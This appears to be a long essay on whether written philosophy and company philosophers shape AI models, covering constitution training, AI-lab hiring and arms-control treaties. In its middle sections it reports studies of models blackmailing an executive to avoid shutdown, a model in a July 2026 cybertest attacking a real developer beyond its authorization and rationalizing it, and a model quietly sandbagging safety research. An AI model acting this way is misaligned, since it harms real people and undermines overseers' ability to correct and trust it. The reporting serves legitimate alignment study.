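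On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei signed but said it was only "a start". By late October, the political mood had turned against AI leaders, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described them as a growing political liability.

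The appeals continued anyway. On November 30 Amodei proposed a law with risk assessments, outside audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to help develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to prove their safeguards before going beyond each limit, because they say even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Anyone who wrote such a limit into law would have to decide what it means for a machine to be a certain amount more intelligent than a person, which is a conceptual question as well as a technical one.

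David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect big companies from small ones. Sacks has a point about fixed costs. A $10 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. How much this matters depends on which models the law would cover, and Amodei presents his proposal as a law for frontier AI. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have complied with the law, which would be an odd request if he only wanted protection from smaller competitors.

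A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its statements. Anthropic has let independent evaluators in, pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. Those steps involve some sacrifice, but six weeks is less than an eighth of a year, and Amodei hopes that pacing will gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Congress had passed no new law by December 2, and VandeHei and Allen found no real enforcement.

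Amodei argues that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them and put national security at risk. With a nine-month lead, for example, they could delay by up to nine months unless China agreed to slow down too. He therefore wants to keep restricting exports of AI technology to China while seeking an agreement. Berkowitz reports that nobody in China was having similar doubts in September. Under these conditions, moral arguments may be able to persuade companies to delay by as much as their lead, but a longer delay would require a reliable agreement between rivals.

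### Autonomous weapons

When one company refuses on moral grounds to let the military use its AI in certain ways, the military can look for another supplier. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* recounts that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter urging the two companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure.

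A treaty could prevent this substitution if enough countries joined, and one precedent is encouraging. In 1995, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. China had advertised such a laser for export, and the United States had been developing others. Campaigners argued that blinding was needlessly cruel. But the lasers were not very important militarily, and commanders did not want their own troops to face them.

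Autonomous weapons are much more useful, and armies are already using them. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules when members of the same convention met in Geneva in November, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Since all 128 members have to agree, the meeting ended on November 21 with a promise to develop rules within two years, without deciding whether they would be binding. After more than a decade of talks, the arguments about human control have led to a deadline for rules, but no army has yet had to give up a weapon because of them.

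Some observers suggest negotiating outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. Campaigners took this route to get anti-personnel landmines banned in 1997, and more than 160 countries eventually joined the treaty, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Many members destroyed their stocks and kept to the ban for decades, even though mines are cheap and useful. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never given up its mines.

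## Whether philosophy written into AI models changes what they do

McNamara and colleagues found that reading a code of ethics made no measurable difference to what software developers said they would do. But a company that builds an AI model can train it on millions of words based on such a code, then test what the model does. If the training works, that counts against the outcome claim, because two models built with the same chips and algorithms could treat people differently depending on what somebody wrote about good behaviour.

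### How a written statement enters a model

Developers use a written statement of values mainly to change a model's weights. If the statement includes a clause against flattery, for example, developers can ask another model to write thousands of documents that reflect that clause, such as essays about honest AI or a story in which an AI tells a novelist that her second chapter drags. They then train the original model to predict these documents word by word, just as it learned from the rest of its training text. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning.

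Developers can also train on example conversations. They put the clause in a model's instructions while it answers the novelist, then delete the instructions and train on the rest of the conversation. The trained model learns to give frank answers without the clause in its instructions.

Developers can also use feedback to teach a model written principles. A judge, usually another model, compares two answers against a principle, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the one the judge preferred. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 called constitutional AI. In OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", published in 2024, models also learn to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before they answer.

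### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic wrote the 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude to read, and treats it as the final authority on the model's character. Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining the company to help with such work. OpenAI has published its Model Spec, which has much the same purpose, since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid their models to help with weapons of mass destruction, but the companies answer some old philosophical questions differently.

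One philosophical question for AI developers is whether to guide a model by rules or by judgement. Anthropic wants "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually", a phrase from its constitution quoted in *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026). It explains most of its reasons to Claude and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases. It also worries that a model trained on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help to an upset user even when this does the user no good, may learn that it is the sort of system that protects itself first. OpenAI relies more on an explicit order of authority, in which its own rules come before a developer's instructions, which come before a user's. Outsiders can check more easily whether a model has followed this order than whether it has shown good judgement.

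The companies also disagree about whether a model should have moral aims of its own. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to make benefiting humanity a goal unless asked, and not to enforce morality on their own initiative. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people it affects and to refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic. But for now it asks Claude to put human oversight above its other values, so Claude could object to a shutdown it thought was wrong but should not resist it.

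Anthropic asks Claude to be more honest than most people are. Claude should basically never tell even a white lie, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. OpenAI treats honesty as a strong default that a user can explicitly change.

Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. In 300,000 real conversations, it found that different Claude models leaned towards different values, and it says each model had slightly different character training. So a company that publishes its intentions for a model still has to measure how the model behaves after training.

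### Training on actions and training on reasons

In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this.

They think a gap in training caused the problem. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

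Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often, in fictional scenarios, it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Doing the right thing in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
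| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | About 3 million | 19% |

Training on about ten thousand examples of good conduct, in dilemmas very like the test, removed only a third of the misbehaviour. To get examples with more ethical reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then deleted these instructions before training. The AI did the right thing in both sets of examples, but training on the set with more reasoning reduced misbehaviour much more.

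The advice conversations were less like the test, because a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks. For example, a nurse might ask whether to skip a safety check so that she can see more patients. Yet 3 million tokens of these conversations improved behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, so it had suppressed misbehaviour in the test without doing much about the cause. Anthropic had already released a model trained on such dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in less similar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer training.

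In another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Many of the stories show an AI getting through a difficult conversation, setting a boundary or staying calm under criticism, and they weren't written to be about blackmail. The benefits of training on the constitution also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

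These large effects are the best evidence so far that a written account of good character can change what a model does in situations its authors never mentioned. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, that their main tests cover only a few kinds of wrongdoing, and that they don't fully understand why the methods work.

### Whether the reasons did the work

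A model might improve after reading good reasons without learning from the reasoning itself. It may instead pick up the habits of whoever wrote its training examples. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that blackmailed people in the same kind of scenario, and traced this largely to the model that had written Gemini's training examples. For certain small sets of questions, removing the examples did not stop the blackmail, but replacing the answers with a different model's did.

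This could explain part of Anthropic's result. Claude was prone to blackmail when it wrote the ten thousand examples of good conduct, and the examples may have passed on some of that tendency even though every one ended well. The instructions to think carefully and oppose deception may then have helped by changing Claude's character as it wrote, regardless of the arguments it gave.

Anthropic's related theory, the persona selection model, is that a model learns from human text to play many characters, and later training mostly selects one of them. Developers would then get human-like behaviour largely by default. If this is right, a constitution may work more as a character sketch than as an argument. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well as theirs.

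Some evidence suggests that what a model learns from an action depends on the reason for it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then started giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This effect almost disappeared when they kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. Only the apparent reason for the code differed, and the model generalized from that. This shows only that a model can pick up a purpose from its examples, not that it can weigh a moral argument.

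### Rewarding good arguments

If reasoning well leads to acting well, developers might reward good moral arguments without rewarding particular conclusions. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with a small model, Gemma-4 4B. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model argued about each dilemma as a Kantian, a utilitarian or a follower of one of three other ethical theories. It wrote eight answers each time, compared them in pairs, and earned a reward for the ones it judged better argued.

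Its judgement of arguments was reasonable to begin with. When people strongly preferred one of two human-written arguments, the model nearly always agreed with them, provided it gave the same verdict in both orders. After training, it had changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
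| Sides with whoever tells the story, from either side | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts a user's questionable framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Before training, if two flatmates quarrelling over rent each asked the model who was right, it would often tell both that they were. After training, it did so about as often but sounded more certain. It had learned a style that used "must" and "should" more, and this style was much the same whichever theory it was defending. It even used fewer Kantian terms when it argued as a Kantian.

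De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model, once for each version of the experiment, on dilemmas from four nineteenth-century Western novels. Larger models might do better. The drop on fables is only three points, and people can reasonably disagree about what a fable teaches. But the experiment is a strong reason not to treat consistency as a sign of good judgement. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt made the untrained model even more consistent, with only 2.1% of its verdicts changing, yet it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

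This fits Anthropic's results if reasons help because of what they recommend. Anthropic's examples supported conduct that the constitution endorses. Gemma could earn its reward by arguing either side of a dilemma well, so the reward did not specifically favor getting better at telling which side was right.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that existing training produces only shallow habits. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict. For example, a user who wants a recipe for poison might ask for a realistic scene in which a chemist teaches an apprentice to make it. Writing the scene would be helpful, but including the recipe could cause harm. Millière thinks people resist such tricks better because they can stop and consider which norm matters more in the circumstances.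 He argues that models cannot do this robustly, and that newer models that reason before answering still have the problem.

Millière wrote before Anthropic's experiments, in which the company tried to teach models something like the deliberation he thought was missing. Examples with ethical reasoning worked better than examples without it, as he might have predicted. His claim that training can produce only shallow habits now looks too strong, though his warning about conflicts between norms has held up well.

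The most troubling evidence comes from a security test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while the model was connected to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

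During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained what it did. They took the model's notes from just before the attack, added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anybody.

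After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even after sixteen additions. Six of the seven models they tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models clearly showed the gap.

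The models' reasoning did little to restrain them. They had considered possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also made excuses. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

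This is the gap Carlsmith feared between knowing what people would endorse and acting on it. People have it too. When Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors, 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating beef or pork was wrong, but 37% had eaten it at their last evening meal, a rate not significantly different from that of other professors.

By May 2026 Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, so it probably used them on Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they would need details of the training to be sure. A later model, Opus 5.5, did not attack in this experiment. That may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test, and a model's good behaviour when it suspects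 a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The experiment is also awkward for anyone who prefers reasons to rules, because a plain prohibition did far more than facts that ought to have led to the same conclusion. The model had sixteen pieces of evidence from which it could have worked out that it should stop, but it never did. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though 12% is still an alarming failure rate for an explicit order. They put the rule and the facts in the model's notes, so this doesn't show which would work better in training.

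People at Anthropic have become more cautious too. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team now works more on catching misconduct that models don't mention in their written reasoning. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had quietly done worse work on some safety research, and linked this to the model's ethical doubts.

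On the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* is more pessimistic about the models of mid-2025. It suggests that they were driven by a tangle of context-dependent mechanisms, and that training changed their apparent preferences but left an underlying drive to play a character. The test in July fits this reading fairly well. But training on advice also improved conduct in scenarios where the model had to act for itself, so its effects extended beyond conversation.

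### Correct, coherent or merely well written

In the experiments, examples that included ethical reasoning usually worked better than examples of the right action alone. Nobody has yet shown that reasons work better than rules, because the instructions Anthropic used to produce its best examples included rules, such as leaving final decisions to humans.

Coherence is clearly not enough. Before the extra training, Claude gave a coherent argument for blackmailing Kyle. Its goal was to serve American interests, it could not do so if he wiped it, and so it had to stop him. It called this an "ethical gray area". After training on advice, it wrote that an AI willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown was the kind that people should shut down. The second argument starts from better premises, which in the case of blackmail are common moral knowledge. Anthropic did not have to settle what morality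 is, and it deliberately leaves that question open in the constitution. None of these experiments tested whether a model needs more exact philosophy for a case like Anna's thousand copies.

A better experiment would train copies of one model on the same cases, with the same right actions, and vary only the explanation of why those actions are right. Suppose that in each case an AI at a drug company could falsify a trial result and refuses. Researchers could then test the copies on two new cases where the explanations lead to different actions. In the first, nobody could discover the lie. In the second, the company asks for fake results, clearly labelled, to test its own fraud detector.

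| Explanation in training | A lie nobody could discover | Fake data for the fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hard to predict | Hard to predict |
| A rule: never produce false results | Refuses | Refuses, wrongly |
| A moral reason: patients rely on the results | Refuses | Helps |
| A selfish reason: liars get caught and replaced | Lies | Helps |
| A good reason that belongs to a different case | Same as no explanation | Same as no explanation |

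These predictions assume that models learn from the content of an explanation. If the copy with misplaced reasons did as well as the one with the moral reason, tone or the writer's character probably produced the result. If the copy with the selfish reason refused to lie even when nobody could find out, it had probably learned the action without learning from the explanation.

The same model would have to write all the explanations, at the same length. Because of what Engels and Nanda found, the researchers should then repeat everything with a different writer. To distinguish reliably between misbehaviour rates of 3% and 6%, they would need roughly 750 test runs for each explanation, and several separately trained copies to make sure the difference didn't come from chance in one training run. They would also have to test each copy on long tasks with real tools in a sealed environment, and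 ask it separately what it thought it ought to do, because a model might give excellent advice about fraud and still commit it.

Even this would not show which moral theory is correct. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the view that only human interests count and another on the view that animals' interests count equally, then ask a panel of people to judge how each runs a simulated farm. The verdict would show only which copy the panel preferred.

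## Whether philosophers have influence inside AI companies

AI companies have to decide whether to train their models to weigh the interests of animals or ignore them. At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, professional philosophers are among the people who work on such choices. If they can change what their employers build or sell, the outcome claim is harder to defend. But companies sometimes ignore their employees' advice, so hiring philosophers is little evidence that philosophers influence what those companies do.

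### Who works where

Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists ten philosophers at the two companies. Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion work at Anthropic. Harvey Lederman announced in July that he was joining Anthropic "to work on alignment and character" and would keep teaching at New York University. He had argued that an Anthropic experiment on introspection showed less than it seemed to, so the company has hired at least one critic of its research.

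Askell probably has the most direct influence on a model. *Claude's Constitution, with Amanda Askell* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) gives her title as head of personality alignment and the constitution's length as 20,000 words. Carlsmith joined to help with the constitution.

The list for Google DeepMind has Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas. Google Workspace describes Gabriel as a staff research scientist in the ethics team. Henry Shevlin, who is not on the list, holds positions at DeepMind and Cambridge. He says he works on machine minds and human-AI relationships, and calls himself a "congenital AI optimist". It is much less clear from public statements how far their work affects the training of Google's models.

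Daily Nous lists no philosophers at OpenAI, though a reader added Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work there. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI had employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" to design ChatGPT's rules. But Altman told the interviewer Tucker Carlson in September 2025 that OpenAI had consulted them, and Moneywise also uses the word "consulted". He did not name the philosophers, and he said that he or the board could overrule decisions about the rules.

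Other philosophers are paid by the task. Samuel Elgin told Daily Nous readers that he gives a model a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its argument, and writes a report for the company on how well it reasoned. An older employer, Cycorp, hired philosophers as "ontological engineers" to write common sense into a database in formal logic. They greatly influenced that product, but the field turned to learning from data instead.

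Nobody has good figures on how many philosophers work at AI companies. In NPR's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026), Benjamin Sutherland of The Economist said he couldn't get numbers but thought the posts were fairly senior. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is quoted in the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) as saying the company has "just hired a whole bunch of" philosophers. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls their departures from universities a "haemorrhaging", but Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) dismisses this as nonsense because there are still far more people with philosophy doctorates than academic jobs for them.

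### The unemployment figures

Journalists often support the story with unemployment figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2024, 5.1% of recent philosophy graduates were unemployed, compared with 7% of computer science graduates. Steinbauer (2026), in the Philosophy Now news column *August/September 2026*, attributes the difference to strong demand for philosophers' skills.

The figures predate the hiring of 2026 and mostly cover people other than those hired. The New York Fed (2026) defines recent graduates as those aged 22 to 27, and few people finish a doctorate before the end of that age range. The group is also far too large for a few AI companies to affect its unemployment rate. If the American workforce included 40,000 philosophy graduates of that age, lowering their unemployment rate by one percentage point would take 400 jobs, forty times the number of philosophers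 on the Daily Nous list.

The underlying survey reaches about 1% of the population each year, or some 400 of those 40,000 graduates, so the rate has a margin of error of about two points either way and fluctuates between releases. It was 9.1% in Statista's *Unemployment rate of recent college graduates in the United States* (2023). Shibu (2025), in *These Are the College Majors With the Lowest Unemployment Rates*, reported 3.2% for philosophy and 6.1% for computer science. If low unemployment measured demand for philosophers, that demand would have fallen between the 2025 release and the latest one.

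Many philosophy graduates go on to further study, and full-time students don't count as unemployed (Techstrong.it, 2026). Among graduates with jobs, 47.1% of those in philosophy do work that doesn't normally require a degree, compared with 19.1% in computer science. Median early-career pay is $52,000 for philosophy graduates and $87,000 for computer science graduates. These figures don't show whether AI companies take the advice of the philosophers who work there.

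### Ethics-washing and "hinkers"

Critics accuse AI companies of ethics-washing, or appearing concerned about ethics to avoid changing what they do. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) makes the harshest version of this accusation. It claims that companies typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project, while refusing any change that would slow development or reduce profits. The Week reports a subtler suspicion, that hiring philosophers is good advertising because it suggests the models are advanced enough to deserve serious people's attention.

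A company with this motive can still end up with a better model, so the motive alone doesn't settle whether philosophers have influence. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) argues that critics of AI companies can lose sight of their own responsibility for the values and behaviours that AI systems embody.

In *Thinkers Into Hinkers*, Akyol (2026) distinguishes thinkers, who ask whether a framework is justified, from "hinkers", who help apply it more efficiently. Akyol expects institutions to reward the second activity more than the first, a risk that doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith. For example, suppose a company asks a philosopher to reduce the share of conversations in which its companion chatbot manipulates lonely users from 4% to 1%. She could define manipulation carefully, meet the target and pass an audit without ever asking whether the company should sell companionship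 to lonely people.

Floridi has proposed that philosophers keep a university post alongside a company one, with the right to publish and dissent. Shevlin and Lederman have similar arrangements. Akyol thinks Floridi's proposal would protect philosophers' independence but not their habits, because daily work at a company may change what they regard as thinking.

Akyol calls this a risk assessment and makes no claim about any particular philosopher. It is plausible as a prediction, because a manager can use a finished policy more easily than a doubt about the company's purpose. But the people who write a constitution also have to decide what belongs in it, including whether a model may tell white lies. DeepMind has also started a venue for questions about purpose, the DeepMind Institute, which has published an essay by the philosopher Stephen Cave on which transformations of society people should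 want. Publishing the essay does not, however, let Cave choose what DeepMind builds.

R. J. Snell makes a more basic objection in *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis. He was responding to a manifesto by Brendan McCord, the entrepreneur who founded the nonprofit Cosmos Institute, but Snell's argument also applies to company philosophers. McCord wanted reason to act as an umpire between pessimists and accelerationists. Snell answers that an umpire has to know the purpose of the game. People can use instrumental reason to find the best way to reach a goal, but not to decide which goals are worth having. Snell thinks that decision requires a substantial account of the human good, which people can only develop within a tradition, and he recommends Aristotle's.

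This is a good objection to a philosopher who only checks a model's arguments for rigour. The experiment on Gemma supports it, since training on well-argued answers made the model more consistent but did not improve its judgement. The objection is weaker against Anthropic's constitution, which contains definite commitments about honesty and harm. Snell also concedes that many people will reject the Aristotelian tradition. So a company with users from every tradition has some reason to look for principles they could all accept as fair, as Gabriel does, even if those principles are thinner than Snell would like.

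### Why Carlsmith took the job

The fullest public reply from a philosopher who took such a job is Carlsmith's, published just before he started. He thought helping to design Claude's character might be the best thing he could do to make the transition to advanced AI go well, though he wasn't sure. He raised a serious objection himself. If the main danger comes from AI that disobeys its constitution, careful wording won't help much, and "seriously, do not take over the world" might be good enough as the first rule. He answered that obedient models could also cause a catastrophe, that the boundary between obeying and disobeying may be unclear, and that the wording could matter for other dangers, such as people misusing AI to gain power.

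He also addressed concerns about being paid by Anthropic. The company has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and could bear a fall in the value of Anthropic's shares. If he could no longer write as much as he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

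Shortly before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote an unusually critical assessment of the company for a future employee. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in that. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence with present knowledge. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else may do it anyway. His defence of working at Anthropic therefore depends partly on the determinists' account of competition.

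The post is a poor advertisement for Anthropic, which counts against the crudest version of the ethics-washing charge. However, Carlsmith wrote it before his first day and showed it to Anthropic's communications staff, and a company can gain credibility by hiring a critic. The post is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates such opinions, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic acts on them.

### Signs of influence

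A determinist can happily accept that philosophers improve a product in ways that customers will pay for. The better test is whether a company follows philosophical advice when the advice is expensive. Outsiders could look for several kinds of event:

| Event | Weak evidence of influence | Strong evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| A training document changes | A philosopher drafts a clause that managers already wanted | A philosopher wins a clause that managers opposed |
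| A company delays a release | It was fixing a security flaw | A philosopher objected, and a rival released first |
| A company drops a product or contract | It was losing money | It was profitable, and a philosopher's objection came first |
| A philosopher publishes dissent | After leaving | While employed, about a current decision, without losing the job |

Training documents provide the clearest evidence of influence so far. Philosophers write Anthropic's constitution, and training on it can change what Claude does. Under one clause, Claude should refuse seriously unethical requests even from Anthropic, which is not something a company would obviously want. But nobody has published a record of the arguments inside the company, so outsiders can't tell which clauses a philosopher had to argue for. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars,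 clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Outsiders can't tell whether these discussions mattered either, but a list of the changes that resulted would show it.

Gabriel's work at DeepMind has had a less visible effect on practice. He criticized reliance on revealed preferences in 2020, but four years later a large report he led found that developers still relied heavily on preferences. *Why big AI labs are hiring more philosophers*, reposted by BenLurkin (2026), relays a report in The Economist that Gabriel credits efforts to build in Socratic humility with an industry-wide fall in hallucinations, or confident false statements by models. That would be an important effect, but customers also dislike false answers, so companies would have worked on the problem even without philosophers.

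Philosophers have had a more traceable effect on model welfare, the question of whether and how to protect the interests of AI systems. In November 2024 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo, David Chalmers and seven others published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. The paper argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or have morally significant agency in the near future, and that companies should acknowledge the issue, assess their models and prepare policies. One of the ten, Kyle Fish, had recently joined Anthropic to work on the subject. Anthropic announced a model welfare programme in April 2025 and published a welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 the next month. That August it gave two models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it promised to keep the weights of released models.

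The philosophers probably made a difference, because the argument came before the measures and customers were not asking for them. Most of the ten worked outside AI companies, which suggests that a philosopher doesn't need a job at one to influence it. But the measures are cheap, and talk of possibly conscious models also makes the product sound impressive. There is no public evidence that concern for a model's welfare has delayed a release or ended a profitable use. Keeling, who works at Google, co-wrote a book on AI welfare, but he did so as a fellow of a university institute, so the book isn't evidence of a Google policy.

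Decisions about military work have cost companies more. Oisín Keohane, a philosopher interviewed for the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026), says that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it". He then mentions Anthropic's refusal over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which led the Pentagon to declare the company a supply chain risk. Nothing public shows that Anthropic's philosophers, rather than its founders, were responsible for this expensive moral decision or for the six-week delay in training its next model.

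Google's record is more discouraging. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed the promise from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis and a colleague gave global competition for leadership in AI as one reason for the new principles. Gabriel and other ethicists had worked at DeepMind for years by then, and nobody has revealed what they advised. The promise lasted almost seven years, but it took a protest by thousands of people to get it, most of them engineers whom Google could not easily replace.

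The sharpest dissent has come from people who were leaving. Kokotajlo, a former philosophy student, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and let them keep their shares. He thus helped change an important policy, but only after resigning. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by another former employee, criticizes Google's contracts with the US Department of Homeland Security and notes that the company had already ignored a large petition. There is no well-known case of a company philosopher who publicly opposed a current product decision, got it reversed and kept the job.

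### Philosophy outside the companies

University philosophers are free to oppose a product, but they usually learn about it later and know less about how it works. Some now have much more money to study AI. Weinberg (2026) reports in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that the London School of Economics has received a $5.3 million donation for a Global Priorities Research Group. The group will mainly study the largest challenges from transformative AI, but also how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings. If each researcher cost $100,000 a year, the donation would pay for ten of them for about five years. The University of Toronto has started a project on artificial consciousness with a large grant from Longview Philanthropy.

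These groups are independent of the companies' managers, but not entirely of the industry's money. The London donation came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. This doesn't mean the foundation will interfere with the research, but philosophers at universities can still depend on money linked to AI companies.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins, says philosophers "aren’t as involved in the conversation as they should be". He explains in Weinberg's *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026) that the philosophy of AI and computing has often been on the margins of the discipline, and that many who work on it have had to teach themselves without a community around them. Lazar is launching an annual volume and a conference in Washington, where he expects much of AI's future to be decided.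 The Cosmos Institute, whose founder Snell criticized, is running a $10,000 manuscript prize alongside them.

Lack of technical training is another obstacle. A doctoral student in AI ethics told Daily Nous readers that most company jobs they had seen required programming skills outside philosophers' training. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* advertises a nine-week summer programme meant to teach graduate students some of the knowledge they lack.

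Demand for a few specialists at AI companies has not saved the philosophy programme at Wichita State University in Kansas. *Wichita State to Eliminate Philosophy Major* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the programme will close in July 2027. State regents put it on an action plan in 2024 because too few students were taking it. The department understood that it needed 25 majors, then learned in January 2026 that only third- and fourth-year students counted. One closure is not a national trend, and this one resulted from enrolment rules rather than AI.

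## Whether people or machines can answer the questions in time

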